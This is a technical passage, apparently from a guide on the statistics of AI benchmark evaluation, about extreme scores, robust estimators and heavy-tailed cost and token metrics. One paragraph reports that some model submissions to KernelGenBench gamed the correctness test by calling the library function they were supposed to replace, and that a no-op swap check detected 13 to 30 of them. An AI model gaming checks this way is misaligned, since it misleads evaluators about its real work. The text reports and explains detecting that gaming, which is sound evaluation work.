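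## What extreme scores represent: real behaviour, faulty measurement or the scoring scale

Whether an extreme score should count depends on where it came from. In the eleven-item example, A scored 20 less than B on one job. If the scores are dollars earned, A may have botched the job, in which case the loss is real behaviour and belongs in any total. The payment log may also have missed a transfer to A, which would make the measurement faulty. Or the scores may be multiples of the usual fee. If that fee was 10 cents, the difference of −20 is only two dollars and looks large because of the scoring scale.

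Extreme scores that reflect real losses should stay in the data, those caused by faulty measurement need correcting, and those produced by the scoring scale are a reason to use a better scale. The median and the trimmed mean reduce the influence of all three, so an analyst can use them without knowing what caused the extreme scores. That helps when there are too many items to read, but it also hides real failures.

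### Reading the extreme items

A handful of items usually produces most of the tail, so checking them by hand is cheap:

1. Sort the items by the absolute size of the paired difference, hide the systems' names and read the largest differences in both directions.
2. Look at the raw output, the reference answer and the log. An empty answer, an error message from the test software or a run that stopped exactly at the time limit points to the measurement.
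3. Recompute the difference in the original units. If it is no longer extreme, the scale produced it.
4. Run both systems on the item again, several times. A failure that comes back is probably real.

Step 4 can confirm a failure but cannot rule one out, because a failure that occurs in one run out of 20 has a 77% chance of not appearing in any of five reruns.

Step 1 covers extreme differences in both directions because people tend to look for faults in results they dislike. Both extreme differences in the eleven-item example count against A, and removing either one puts A ahead, so A's developer has an incentive to inspect only those two items. Also checking a random sample of ordinary items gives an estimate of the error rate for the whole test.

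Patterson and colleagues found that DQN's rare failures were real, and they compare the case with experiments on rats. Researchers often exclude rats that keep performing badly, because geneticists have identified genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks. Reinforcement learning researchers have no comparable knowledge to justify removing a run, so Patterson and colleagues urge caution. Their standard, that a score should be dropped only when there is evidence of its cause beyond the score itself, is a good one for any test.

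### Broken items, graders and time limits

In *KernelGenBench*, a test of low-level routines written by language models, a task can score zero without a wrong answer. The correctness test stops any routine that runs for more than 300 seconds, so one that needs 301 seconds counts the same as one that would never finish. The test also compares each routine with a reference version on the same hardware. If the software for that hardware lacks the reference version, the task counts as a failure, even though nobody could check the answer.

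Such a rule can make a system look worse than it is, but analysts can often calculate the most it could have lowered the score. The success rate of AutoKernel, an agent specialized in this work, fell 62 points, from 87% on NVIDIA hardware to 25% on Iluvatar CoreX. Another agent, AKO4all, solved at least 75% of the same tasks on Iluvatar CoreX, so missing references can explain at most 25 points of AutoKernel's drop.

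Measurement errors can also inflate a system's score. One submission to *KernelGenBench* declared its own routine but got its result by calling the library function it was supposed to replace. The test software caught this by swapping the declared routine for one that does nothing and rerunning the program. If the output stays the same, the routine contributed nothing to it. Checks like this caught 13 submissions when models had one attempt per task and 30 when they had up to five.

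Time limits can hide extreme scores as well as create them. In reinforcement learning, an *episode cutoff* ends an attempt after a fixed number of steps and returns the agent to the start. Early versions of Mountain Car, the task with the weak engine, had no cutoff, and simple agents took a few thousand steps on their first attempt. A version from 2016 stops every attempt after 200 steps. This limit made the algorithm EQRC look better and more consistent in Patterson and colleagues' tests.

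An invented example with five attempts shows why. Without a cutoff they would take 120, 130, 150, 400 and 3,000 steps, and fewer steps are better:

| Cutoff | Mean steps | Standard deviation | Median steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 38 | 150 |
| 500 | 260 | 177 | 150 |
| 10,000 | 760 | 1,258 | 150 |

The median is the same in every row because a cutoff cannot affect it while fewer than half of the attempts reach the limit. This is an advantage in the many tests that need a time limit. But the median does not show that two of the five attempts had problems, so the analyst should also report the share of attempts that hit the limit.

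Patterson and colleagues accept cutoffs in principle, since bad luck can leave an agent stuck for ever, but they recommend long ones. A short cutoff is legitimate if users would give up at the same point, because it is then part of the task and the mean under that cutoff is the right one to report.

### Tails that come from dividing by a baseline

Researchers often divide each score by a baseline system's score so that they can average over tasks with different units. The huge ratios that come from a baseline close to zero can decide the winner. Suppose two tasks are both scored out of 100:

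| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50 | 0.5 |
| A | 80 | 1 |
| B | 60 | 1.5 |

A's ratios are 1.6 and 2, with a mean of 1.8. B's are 1.2 and 3, with a mean of 2.1. B has the higher mean because it scores half a point more on task 2, which both systems fail almost completely, even though A leads by 20 points on task 1. If a rerun of the baseline scores 2 on task 2 instead of 0.5, the mean ratios become 1.05 for A and 0.98 for B, which puts A ahead although neither system has changed.

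Agarwal and colleagues found this kind of tail on Procgen, a set of 16 games that tests whether agents can cope with levels they have not seen. Papers reported scores relative to those of PPO, the algorithm on which most of the competing methods build. These scores were heavy-tailed, so the mean depended largely on a few games. Agarwal and colleagues recommend using each game's estimated minimum and maximum instead:

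$$\frac{\text{score}-\text{minimum}}{\text{maximum}-\text{minimum}}$$

Dividing by the full range puts every score in that range between 0 and 1. With a range of 0 to 100 in the two-task example, A averages 0.41 and B averages 0.31, regardless of the baseline scores. The method needs a sensible minimum and maximum, which are hard to set for metrics such as cost.

Atari's human-normalized scores have a milder form of the same problem, because the denominator is small for games where the human player barely beat random play. This may partly explain why Lim and colleagues found entire games in the top quarter of scores.

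A scale can also distort an average when no baseline is involved. Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, give an example with three systems and six tasks, where lower scores are better:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Sum of scores | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 5 | 10 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 16.72 | 13 |
| B | 0.1 | 4 | 13 | 0.01 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 19.61 | 12 |
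| C | 0.0 | 3 | 15 | 0.03 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 20.23 | 11 |

A comes first and C last on the sum of scores, the same order as on task 3, which has the largest numbers. C is the best system on three of the six tasks and comes first on the sum of ranks. Dividing the task 3 scores by ten, as a change of unit would, gives sums of 7.72, 7.91 and 6.73, and C then comes first on the sum of scores too. Such a change never affects the ranks.

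Colombo and colleagues tested the effect of scale in simulations with 20 systems and 20 tasks. When they doubled the scores on one task, the ranking by means had an error above 90%, while rankings based on ranks did not change. An error that large means the order was almost completely reversed. Rescaling a task that orders the systems correctly can't reverse the ranking, so the rescaled task presumably had scores in reverse order, like those in the paper's test of manipulation. The simulation therefore shows how much harm one bad task can do when its scale is large, rather than the usual effect of changing units.

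The effect was smaller on real leaderboards. On each of the language benchmarks GLUE, SuperGLUE and XTREME, the same system came first by mean and by ranks, and the correlation between the two full rankings was between 0.82 and 0.92. But the system that came third by mean on XTREME came sixth by ranks.

Colombo and colleagues don't consider normalization a complete remedy, because it ignores how difficult each task is and some metrics have no upper or lower limit. A drawback of ranks, as of counting wins, is that the result can depend on which other systems are in the comparison.

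### Which comparisons survive a change of scale

An increasing transformation, such as taking logarithms, changes the scores but not their order. The middle score is still in the middle, so if A has the higher median on one scale, it has the higher median on all of them. (This holds exactly for an odd number of scores. With an even number, the convention of averaging the middle two can break it.)

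Transforming the scores can change which system has the higher mean. Suppose A scores 1 and 9 on two items and B scores 4 on both. A's mean is higher, at 5 against 4. Taking square roots of the scores makes both means 2, and taking logarithms instead gives B the higher mean.

The median of the paired differences doesn't have it either, because subtracting two scores uses the distance between them. Here are four invented items:

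| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 30 | 1 | 1 | |
| B | 1 | 20 | 5 | 100 | |
| A minus B | +99 | +10 | −4 | −99 | +3 |
| Difference of logarithms (base 10) | +2.00 | +0.18 | −0.70 | −2.00 | −0.26 |

System A is ahead on the original scale and system B on the log scale. If the number of items is odd and there are no ties, changing the scale can't change the sign of the median difference, because the sign depends only on which system won more items. The size of the median difference can still change.

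Applying an increasing transformation to the scores doesn't change win counts or the sign test. It can change the Wilcoxon test, which ranks the sizes of the differences, and the IQM, which drops the same scores on either scale but averages the rest. An analyst who doubts the scale therefore has a good reason to compare the two systems' medians or count wins, but a much weaker reason to use the median of the differences.

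### The geometric mean

When ratios matter more than differences, the analyst can take logarithms first, average them and convert back. The result is the *geometric mean*:

$$G = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln x_i\right) = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}x_i\right)^{1/n}$$

*KernelGenBench* uses the geometric mean to average speed-ups, where a speed-up is the time of the reference routine divided by the time of the new one. If a new routine is half as fast in one test and twice as fast in another, its speed-ups are 0.5 and 2. Their arithmetic mean is 1.25, which suggests a gain, but their geometric mean is 1, because halving and doubling cancel out on the log scale. The benchmark averages first over the tests of each routine and then over routines, so that a routine with many tests doesn't count more than others.

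It also defines the median as its most conservative summary and the IQM as a way to reduce noise from the tails. For eight invented speed-ups of 0.25, 0.5, 0.8, 1, 1, 1.25, 2 and 8, the four statistics compare as follows:

| | Mean | Geometric mean | IQM | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original speed-ups | 1.85 | 1.09 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| The 8 becomes 80 | 10.85 | 1.45 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

The geometric mean reduces the effect of the extreme value but, unlike the IQM and the median, still counts it.

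The geometric mean also removes the dependence on the baseline. In the two-task example, the geometric mean of the ratios is 1.79 for A and 1.90 for B with the original baseline, and 0.89 and 0.95 after the rerun. B is 6% ahead both times because dividing B's result by A's cancels the baseline. However, B's lead still comes from scoring 1.5 against A's 1 on task 2, which on the log scale outweighs A's 80 against B's 60 on task 1. The geometric mean doesn't show whether that half point matters.

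According to Fuhr (2017), in *Some Common Mistakes In IR Evaluation, And How They Can Be Avoided* (IR is information retrieval, the study of search engines), the arithmetic mean is appropriate if the gap between two systems is about the same size on low-scoring and high-scoring items. If the gap grows in proportion to the scores, the geometric mean is appropriate. An analyst can check which case applies by correlating the differences with the scores. In Fuhr's example, A scores 0.2 and 0.5 on two queries and B scores 0.18 and 0.54. B has the higher arithmetic mean, 0.36 against 0.35. But A has the higher geometric mean, because B scores 10% lower than A on the first query and only 8% higher on the second.

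Costs also often vary by multiples rather than fixed amounts, so the geometric mean suits them. Like the median, however, it describes the cost of a typical task, not the total cost.

A single zero score makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other scores are. Some analysts avoid this by adding a small constant to every score, but the choice of constant can change which system ranks higher. Suppose system A scores 0, 0.9 and 0.9 and system B scores 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding 0.01 to every score gives geometric means of 0.20 for A and 0.26 for B, while adding 0.1 gives 0.46 for A and 0.37 for B.

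Leaving out the failures is no better, since it removes the worst results from the average. *KernelGenBench* computes each system's speed-up only over the tasks it solved. For routines from vLLM, a program for running language models, the highest speed-up was 2.05, from a model that solved one task out of 50. *KernelGenBench* warns against ranking systems by this number and recommends comparing their speed on tasks they all solved.

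### The dispute over averaging reciprocal ranks

Search researchers have argued about whether some metrics should be averaged. Their main example is *reciprocal rank*, which scores a list of search results as $1/r$, where $r$ is the position of the first relevant result. The score is 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and 0 if nothing relevant appears.

Fuhr objects that dropping from first place to second lowers the score by half a point, as much as dropping from second place to finding nothing. In Fuhr's view, the scores therefore form an *ordinal scale*, which gives only an order, like finishing positions in a race. A mean requires an *interval scale*, on which equal differences mean the same thing everywhere, as they do for temperature. The median would be allowed, but most systems would have the same median.

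Suppose system A puts the first relevant result in positions 1, 2 and 4 on three queries, and system B puts it in position 2 every time. A has the better mean reciprocal rank, 0.58 against 0.50, but B has the better mean position, 2 against 2.33. Fuhr recommends averaging positions, which measure how far a user has to read.

The choice of metric also determines which queries are extreme. If A's positions were 1, 1 and 100, the 100 would dominate A's mean position of 34. On the reciprocal scale, position 100 scores 0.01, almost the same as the 0.02 for position 50, and A's mean is 0.67, still ahead of B. The metric therefore makes the tail larger or smaller before anyone decides whether to trim the extreme scores or keep them.

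Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, defends averaging these scores. In his example, a search company learns from market research that users would pay 1 cent for a page with a relevant result in first place, 0.5 cents for second, 0.33 for third and 0.25 for fourth. Over ten queries with five firsts, one second, three thirds and one fourth, it would earn 6.75 cents. The average of 0.675 cents per query is the mean reciprocal rank, and it is an ordinary amount of money. Moffat concludes that critics need evidence about what users value, and that uneven gaps between scores do not prove their case. He notes that Tetsuya Sakai made a similar objection in 2020, asking why users could not value Fuhr's two steps equally.

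Fuhr and two colleagues proposed replacing a metric's possible values with evenly spaced ones in the same order. For reciprocal rank, each lost place would then lower the score by the same amount. Moffat doubts that a user would mind the first relevant result dropping from position 99 to 100 as much as from 1 to 2.

Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022), in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"*, reply that a good reason for choosing some numbers doesn't turn them into an interval scale. They call a statement *meaningful* if no permissible change of scale alters whether it is true. Their example uses five temperatures each from Paris and Rome. The mean is lower in Paris in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, so that comparison is meaningful. The geometric mean is higher in Paris in Celsius (5.40 against 5.27 in Rome) but lower in Fahrenheit (46.74 against 48.17).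 The geometric mean therefore needs a scale with a true zero, such as time or cost.

The two sides disagree about which changes of scale are permissible. If reciprocal rank only puts result pages in order, any increasing transformation is as good as the original, and which system has the higher mean depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. Most transformations are wrong, however, if reciprocal rank measures value to the user. Ferrante and colleagues go too far when they reject Moffat's comparison with professors' salaries because the steps between pay grades are unequal. The average salary is still meaningful, since ten professors who together cost 8,250 dollars a week cost an average of 825 dollars each, whatever the steps between grades.

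But the prices in Moffat's search example are invented, unlike salaries on a payroll. Moffat (2023) still holds that any scoring is acceptable if it reflects how users read the results, so the researcher has to show that it does. Experiments in which people say which of two result pages they prefer can provide some of the evidence. Without it, the analyst can at least check whether the same system wins under other reasonable scorings, and in Fuhr's example it does not.

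Moffat also warns that a metric suitable for averaging may still be unsuitable for a particular significance test. He advises choosing the metric first and then the test.

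## How unstable the sample mean is, and what the alternatives cost

Even when the extreme scores are real and the analyst wants the mean, a limited sample may estimate it badly, and how badly depends on how heavy the tail is. As the sample grows, the error shrinks at a known rate if the variance is finite but much more slowly if it is infinite, and for some distributions it doesn't shrink.

### When the variance is finite

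If the scores come independently from a population with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error of the mean of $n$ scores is $\sigma/\sqrt n$, whatever the shape of the distribution. Halving the standard error takes four times as many scores. In the eleven-item example the standard error is 2.32, and reducing it to 0.5 would take about 236 items.

The standard error does not show how often very large errors occur. Analysts usually get that from the normal approximation, by which the sample mean lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true mean 95% of the time and within 3.29 standard errors 99.9% of the time. As Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, point out, this holds only in the limit of large samples. For a fixed $n$, a finite variance guarantees only Chebyshev's inequality, by which, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

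$$|\bar x-\mu| \le \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n\delta}}$$

That is 4.5 standard errors at 95% confidence and 31.6 at 99.9%. Without further assumptions, hardly any better guarantee exists for the sample mean.

Bounded scores limit how unstable the sample mean can be. If two systems' scores lie between 0 and 1, the standard error of the mean difference on 1,000 items can't exceed 0.032.

### A tail with infinite variance

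The *Pareto distribution* with minimum 1 is the standard model of a strictly heavy tail. The probability that a value exceeds $x$ is

$$P(X>x) = x^{-a}$$

A smaller *tail index* $a$ means a heavier tail. The variance is infinite when $a \le 2$, and the mean is also infinite when $a \le 1$. With $a = 1.5$, the mean is $a/(a-1) = 3$ and the median is $2^{1/a} \approx 1.59$. One value in a thousand exceeds 100, and one in a million exceeds 10,000.

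The largest of $n$ values from this population is typically around $n^{2/3}$, because a share $1/n$ of the population lies above that point. Dividing by $n$ shows that this single value adds about $n^{-1/3}$ to the sample mean. The error of the mean shrinks at the same rate, so halving it takes eight times the data instead of four. The median's standard error is about $1.06/\sqrt n$:

| Items | Error of the mean, relative to 100 items | Standard error of the median |
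|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 0.106 |
| 800 | 50% | 0.037 |
| 6,400 | 25% | 0.013 |
| 51,200 | 12.5% | 0.005 |

The sample mean is also more likely to be too low than too high. In large samples, about two thirds of the sample means fall below the true value of 3, and the rest overshoot it by more on average. In a sample of 1,000, the largest value usually adds something like 0.1 to the mean, but in about 3% of such samples it is above 1,000 and adds at least 1.

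The median is far more stable, but it estimates 1.59, not 3. A more sophisticated estimator of the mean would not help much either. Lugosi and Mendelson report a theorem for distributions where the average of $|X-\mu|^{1+\alpha}$ is finite for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, though the variance may be infinite. For any estimator, there is some distribution of this kind on which the error shrinks no faster than $n^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, this rate is again $n^{-1/3}$.

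### An average that never settles

The *Cauchy distribution* is a symmetric bell curve with density

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\pi(1+x^2)}$$

The standard Cauchy distribution has such heavy tails that it has no mean. Half of its values lie between −1 and 1. The average of $n$ independent Cauchy values has the same distribution as a single value, so the average of a million values still has a 50% chance of being more than 1 away from the centre. This follows from the characteristic function, a transform of the distribution which, for a sum of independent values, is the product of their characteristic functions. For one value the function is $e^{-|t|}$, and for an average of $n$ values it is $(e^{-|t|/n})^n = e^{-|t|}$.

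The median has no such trouble. Its standard error is about $1.57/\sqrt n$, or 0.16 for 100 values.

The ratio of two independent normal variables with mean zero follows a Cauchy distribution. A benchmark can come close to this when it reports, for each item, the share of the gap between a baseline and a human that a system closes. If the gap is small and noisy enough to be either positive or negative, some ratios will be enormous in either direction, and adding items won't make their average more stable.

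### The precision of the median and the trimmed mean

In a large sample the variance of the median is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{median}) \approx \frac{1}{4\,n\,f(m)^2}$$

where $f(m)$ is the density of the population at its median $m$. The share of a sample that falls below $m$ varies around one half with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt n)$. Dividing by the density converts this error in the share into an error on the scale of the scores. The median is therefore precise when many scores lie close to it, and the far tail has no influence on its precision.

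*Relative efficiency* is the variance of the mean divided by the variance of the alternative. The median's efficiency is $4\sigma^2 f(m)^2$, which is 64% for normal data, so the median of 1,000 normal values is about as precise as the mean of 637.

For the 25% trimmed mean (the IQM) of a symmetric population, one first computes the variance that would remain if every value in the outer quarters moved to the nearest quartile. Dividing that by $0.25\,n$ gives the variance of the trimmed mean. For a normal population with variance 1, the result is $0.299/(0.25\,n) = 1.195/n$, an efficiency of 84%. The figures for three symmetric populations are:

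| Population | Median | 25% trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 64% | 84% |
| Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom | 162% | 197% |
| Laplace (a sharp peak with exponential tails) | 200% | 163% |

The mean can be a poor choice even when the variance is finite, as it is in all three of these populations. On the t distribution, the mean needs about twice as many items as the IQM for the same precision. The IQM is never much less precise here than the better of the mean and the median, and in the Atari study it needed far fewer runs than the median.

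In a skewed population the three statistics estimate different quantities, so one may have a smaller standard error only because the quantity it estimates is smaller. For the invented system A, whose costs are lognormal, the standard error on 100 tasks is $0.19 for the median and $0.90 for the mean. Relative to the quantities being estimated, these errors are 19% and 29%, a much narrower gap. Skewness alone also doesn't guarantee that the median has the smaller standard error. For an exponential distribution, which has a skewness of 2, the mean and the median have the same standard error in large samples. Since the median is 31% lower than the mean, its relative error is larger.

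### Bias when one system has fewer runs

The sample median is biased when the sample is small and the population is skewed. *Reaction Times and other Skewed Distributions* (Rousselet and Wilcox, 2020) repeats a 1988 simulation of reaction times, using 12 distributions that all have a mean of 600 milliseconds. The most skewed has a median of 509 ms, which the sample median overestimated by 41 ms on average with 4 observations, 18 ms with 10 and 1 ms with 100. The sample median is as likely to land at the 40th percentile of the population as at the 60th. With a long right tail, the 60th percentile is further from the true median, so the errors do not average to zero.

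This bias largely cancels out if both conditions have the same number of observations. Rousselet and Wilcox simulated experiments with unequal numbers, where each participant had 200 trials in one condition and fewer in the other. They took each participant's median in each condition and tested the average difference across participants. Both conditions had the same distribution, so any significant result was a false positive. With 200 participants, very skewed distributions and only 10 or 20 trials in the smaller condition, more than half of the tests were significant. Adding participants raised the false positive rate because the standard error shrank while the bias stayed the same.

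An AI benchmark has the same structure, with items in place of participants and repeated runs in place of trials. Suppose a leaderboard has 50 runs per item for an old system, and a developer adds a new system with five runs per item. If the leaderboard takes the median cost of each item's runs and averages these medians over items, the new system will look more expensive than it is.

Rousselet and Wilcox tested two corrections, both of which worked on average:

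- Redraw the sample many times with the bootstrap and average the medians. The bias is that average minus the original median, and the analyst subtracts it from the original.
- Draw many random subsets from the larger group, each as large as the smaller group, and average their medians. Both groups then have the same bias.

The bootstrap correction can make a single estimate worse. In one sample of ten, the median was 536 ms and the true value was 509 ms, but the correction moved the estimate to 349 ms. A third option is to compute the median of the participants' differences instead of their mean. The sample median is too high about as often as it is too low, so this option kept the false positive rate near 5%.

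By that second standard, the sample mean is the biased one. On skewed distributions a typical small sample gives a value below the true mean, as in the Pareto example, and only the average over many samples is right. Rousselet and Wilcox therefore reject the 1988 paper's advice never to use medians with unequal numbers of trials. They don't recommend the median in every case either. When they added 20 ms to every response in one condition, the mean detected the difference more often than the median for every number of trials and participants they tried. The first quartile did much better than both, because the fast responses varied least.

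### Gaps and ties near the middle

The formula for the median's variance fails when few scores lie near the median. Suppose each of an agent's runs is equally likely to score around 0.2 or around 0.8. The sample median falls in whichever group is larger, so even after a million runs it is as likely to be near 0.2 as near 0.8. The sample mean converges to 0.5, with a standard error of about $0.3/\sqrt n$.

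Ties cause a similar problem. On a 1-to-5 scale, suppose 52% of a system's answers score 4 or 5, so the population median is 4. In samples of 100 answers, the median is 3 or lower about 31% of the time. For tied data, Rousselet and Wilcox recommend the *Harrell-Davis estimator*, which averages all the sorted values and gives the most weight to those near the middle. It is smoother than the ordinary median, but the bootstrap bias correction doesn't work on it.

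### Estimators that still aim at the mean

An analyst who needs the mean but distrusts the sample mean can reduce the influence of extreme values without switching to another target.

*Winsorising* replaces the extreme values with the nearest remaining ones instead of dropping them. In the eleven-item example, replacing the −20 with −12 and the 4 with 3 gives a mean of −0.36, so B stays ahead. Dropping those two values instead gives a mean of +0.56, which puts A ahead. Winsorising two values at each end gives +2.0, the same as the IQM.

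The share of scores that an estimator drops or replaces determines what it estimates. An IQM always drops half of the scores, so on skewed data it never converges to the mean. Lugosi and Mendelson analyse an estimator that replaces a smaller share as the sample grows. It splits $2n$ scores into two halves, uses the first half to set a lower and an upper limit, and replaces any score in the second half that falls outside them with the nearest limit. At 95% confidence, the limits exclude about 27 scores at each end of the first half, whether it contains 1,000 scores or 100,000. The share at each end falls from 2.7% to 0.027%, and the estimate approaches the mean.

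*Median-of-means* works as follows:

1. Choose the confidence level $1-\delta$ and set the number of blocks $k$ to $8\ln(1/\delta)$, rounded up.
2. Shuffle the scores and divide them into $k$ blocks of equal size.
3. Compute the mean of each block.
4. Take the median of the block means.

An extreme value can spoil only the block that contains it, so the estimate goes badly wrong only if at least half of the block means do. With a finite variance and probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is at most

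$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{32\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

The logarithm makes a large difference at very high confidence. With $\delta$ at one in a million, the median-of-means bound is 21 standard errors of the mean, while Chebyshev's is 1,000. At the usual 95% level, however, the median-of-means bound is 9.8 standard errors and Chebyshev's is only 4.5. The median-of-means bound is smaller only above a confidence level of about 99.4%. The guarantee is useful for a system that makes thousands of estimates and must avoid even one bad failure, but it does little for a researcher who compares two models once.

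When scores are not too heavy-tailed and there are many blocks, the method's variance approaches $\sigma^2\pi/(2n)$, 57% more than the sample mean's.

With few items, the result can depend on how the shuffle assigns them to blocks. When the eleven differences are split into three blocks, A is ahead if the −12 and the −20 fall in the same block, because the other two block means are positive. If they fall in different blocks, as in (1, 1, 2, −12), (2, 2, 3, −20) and (3, 3, 4), the block means are −2, −3.25 and 3.33, and their median puts B ahead. At 95% confidence the rule requires 24 blocks, so the method is not meant for eleven items.

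*Catoni's estimator* starts from the fact that the sample mean is the value $y$ at which the deviations $x_i-y$ add up to zero. Catoni puts each deviation through a function $\psi$ that grows slowly, and solves

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\psi\big(\theta\,(x_i-y)\big)=0, \qquad \psi(x)=\ln\!\left(1+x+\tfrac{x^2}{2}\right)\ \text{for } x\ge 0$$

with $\psi(-x)=-\psi(x)$. Small deviations count almost in full, since $\psi(0.1)$ is 0.0998, but $\psi(100)$ is only 8.5. The scale $\theta$ depends on the variance, the sample size and the confidence level. At 95% confidence and for large $n$, the error is at most about 2.7 standard errors, much closer to the 1.96 of the normal approximation than Chebyshev's 4.5. If the sample standard deviation of 7.68 is close to the true one, Catoni's estimate for the eleven differences is about −0.8, so B is still ahead.

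These methods assume independent scores. Catoni's estimator also requires the variance, or an upper limit on it, which analysts with heavy-tailed data rarely know. Median-of-means does not, and it works even when the variance is infinite, though its error then shrinks only at the slow rate of the Pareto example. All of the methods require a confidence level chosen in advance. Lugosi and Mendelson reproduce a proof by Devroye, Lerasle and two colleagues that, if the analyst knows only that the variance is finite, no single estimator can control its errors across very different confidence levels as well as is possible with normal data.

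No method can make up for extremes that are missing from the sample. Lugosi and Mendelson show this with two populations that are almost entirely zeros, one with a rare value of $+c$ and the other with a rare value of $-c$. A sample of zeros is equally likely from both, so no estimator can use it to distinguish their means. Similarly, someone who has ten good DQN runs and no failures can't tell from those runs whether rare failures lower the true mean.

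### How heavy the tails of AI metrics are

Unbounded metrics such as tokens, cost and time can come close to having infinite variance. A lognormal distribution roughly fits many of these metrics, and its one shape parameter, the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the logarithms, determines how many items an analyst needs. Under this distribution, a standard error of 10% requires $100\,(e^{\sigma^2}-1)$ independent items for the mean and $100\,\sigma^2\pi/2$ for the median. The median needs fewer items when $\sigma$ is above about 0.9, where the mean is about 1.5 times the median.

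The first row of the table comes from *Agent Factories for High Level Synthesis* (2026), in which Claude agents optimised hardware designs. The others come from the TraceLab data on coding agents, for which Zhu and colleagues published means and percentiles. The values of $\sigma$ are rough fits to those figures:

| Metric | Median | Mean | $\sigma$ | Items for the mean | Items for the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
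| Tokens per hardware-design run | 5.82 million | 7.67 million | 0.7 | 63 | 77 |
| Cost per request | $0.33 | $1.01 | 1.5 | 850 | 350 |
| Time per request | 38 seconds | 4.3 minutes | 1.8 | 2,450 | 510 |
| Cost per session | $0.61 | $9.70 | 2.4 | 31,600 | 900 |

The hardware-design runs are skewed, with the largest using 45.33 million tokens, but their mean is still usable. The mean cost of a whole coding session, $9.70, is less stable. Even with all 4,265 sessions, its standard error would be about a quarter of its value.

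Much of the skew comes from the unit of analysis. The mean cost of a session, which contains one or more requests, is 16 times the median. The ratio is 3 for a single request and about 1.6 for a single step, or one call to the model. If the question is about the cost of a request, an analyst can therefore reduce the skew by comparing systems request by request. But requests from the same session are not independent, so 9 requests from one session carry less information than 9 from separate sessions.

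Nobody can tell whether the variance of session costs is finite. A lognormal curve with a median of $0.61 and $\sigma$ = 2.4 puts the 90th percentile at $13.2 (actual $13.4) and the 99th at $162 (actual $178), so it fits closely. But a Pareto tail through the same two actual percentiles has an index of 0.89, and if it continued forever, even the mean would be infinite. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) sets out a protocol for estimating tail shape, which includes checking how well the curve fits and whether the estimate changes with where the tail is assumed to begin. An error in the index can change the mean substantially. In the Pareto example, an estimate of 1.4 instead of 1.5 would raise the mean from 3 to 3.5.

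Response length is heavy-tailed even for a single prompt. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) measured 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Averaged across prompts, the skewness was 3.10, the 99th percentile was 10.8 times the median, and the standard deviation was 1.09 times the mean. The mean length over four runs of a typical prompt therefore has a standard error of more than half the mean.

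The paper offers an explanation. Suppose each response has its own fixed probability $p$ of stopping after any given token. The chance that it runs past $n$ tokens is $(1-p)^n$, and the overall chance is the average of this over all responses. If $p$ were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average would be

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

This tail is so heavy that the mean length would be infinite. Real models don't have a fixed stopping probability, but the probability stays low for a long time once a response begins a long explanation or a large block of code.

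A *log-t distribution*, which has a heavier tail than the lognormal and no finite mean, passed a test of fit for 93% of the prompts, compared with 60% for the lognormal and 11% for the exponential. With only 100 responses per prompt, these tests provide little evidence about the far tail. *ServeGen* (2025), which analysed requests to models in production, found that exponential distributions fitted output lengths well in all but one workload, while input lengths needed a mixture of Pareto and lognormal. A mixture can't have a lighter tail than its parts, so the log-t and exponential fits to output lengths cannot both describe the far tail of the same workload. Analysts should check their own data before assuming that every token count is heavy-tailed.

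Multi-agent systems come closest to the Pareto example. In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) recorded 1.5 million interactions in groups of 8 to 512 agents and measured how much further activity each piece of reasoning set off. The sizes followed power laws with density exponents between 2 and 3, which correspond to tail indices between 1 and 2. An unbounded tail with such an index has a finite mean and an infinite variance. Context limits and token budgets cut off the tail here, but the largest events grew with the number of agents.

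Production traffic also has long tails. In *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (2026), the median agent session had two requests, 5% had at least 76 and 1% had at least 250. Most of the longest sessions contained only human-triggered work, so a test built from automated tasks could miss most of the tail.

In a cost comparison of two agents, the tail may come from the tasks they fail. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* compares token use on 230 coding tasks that all eight models solved and 100 that none did. In that study, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 each used less than half a million more tokens on the failures than on the successes, while Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more. Comparing only solved tasks would remove much of the gap between models, but it would also leave out money that a user would really spend.

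In practice, every one of these metrics has a cap, such as a token limit or a budget, so the true variance is finite and the $\sigma/\sqrt n$ formula applies again. But $\sigma$ then depends on the cap. If the Pareto example with index 1.5 is capped at 1,000, the mean is 2.94, the standard deviation is 10.7, and a standard error of 10% takes about 1,330 items. With a cap of 1,000,000, the mean barely changes, to 3.00, but the standard deviation is 63 and the same precision takes about 44,000 items. The median needs about 45 items with either cap.

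## Whether t tests, bootstrap tests and rank tests keep their error rates

A noisy mean does not by itself cause false positives, because the t test divides the mean difference by an estimate of its noise. The test's error rate becomes unreliable when that estimate is wrong, and skewed scores make it wrong in a predictable direction. Some analysts switch to ranks or medians only because they distrust the t test on such scores, so it matters how large the error is and whether the alternatives do better.

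### What the t test needs

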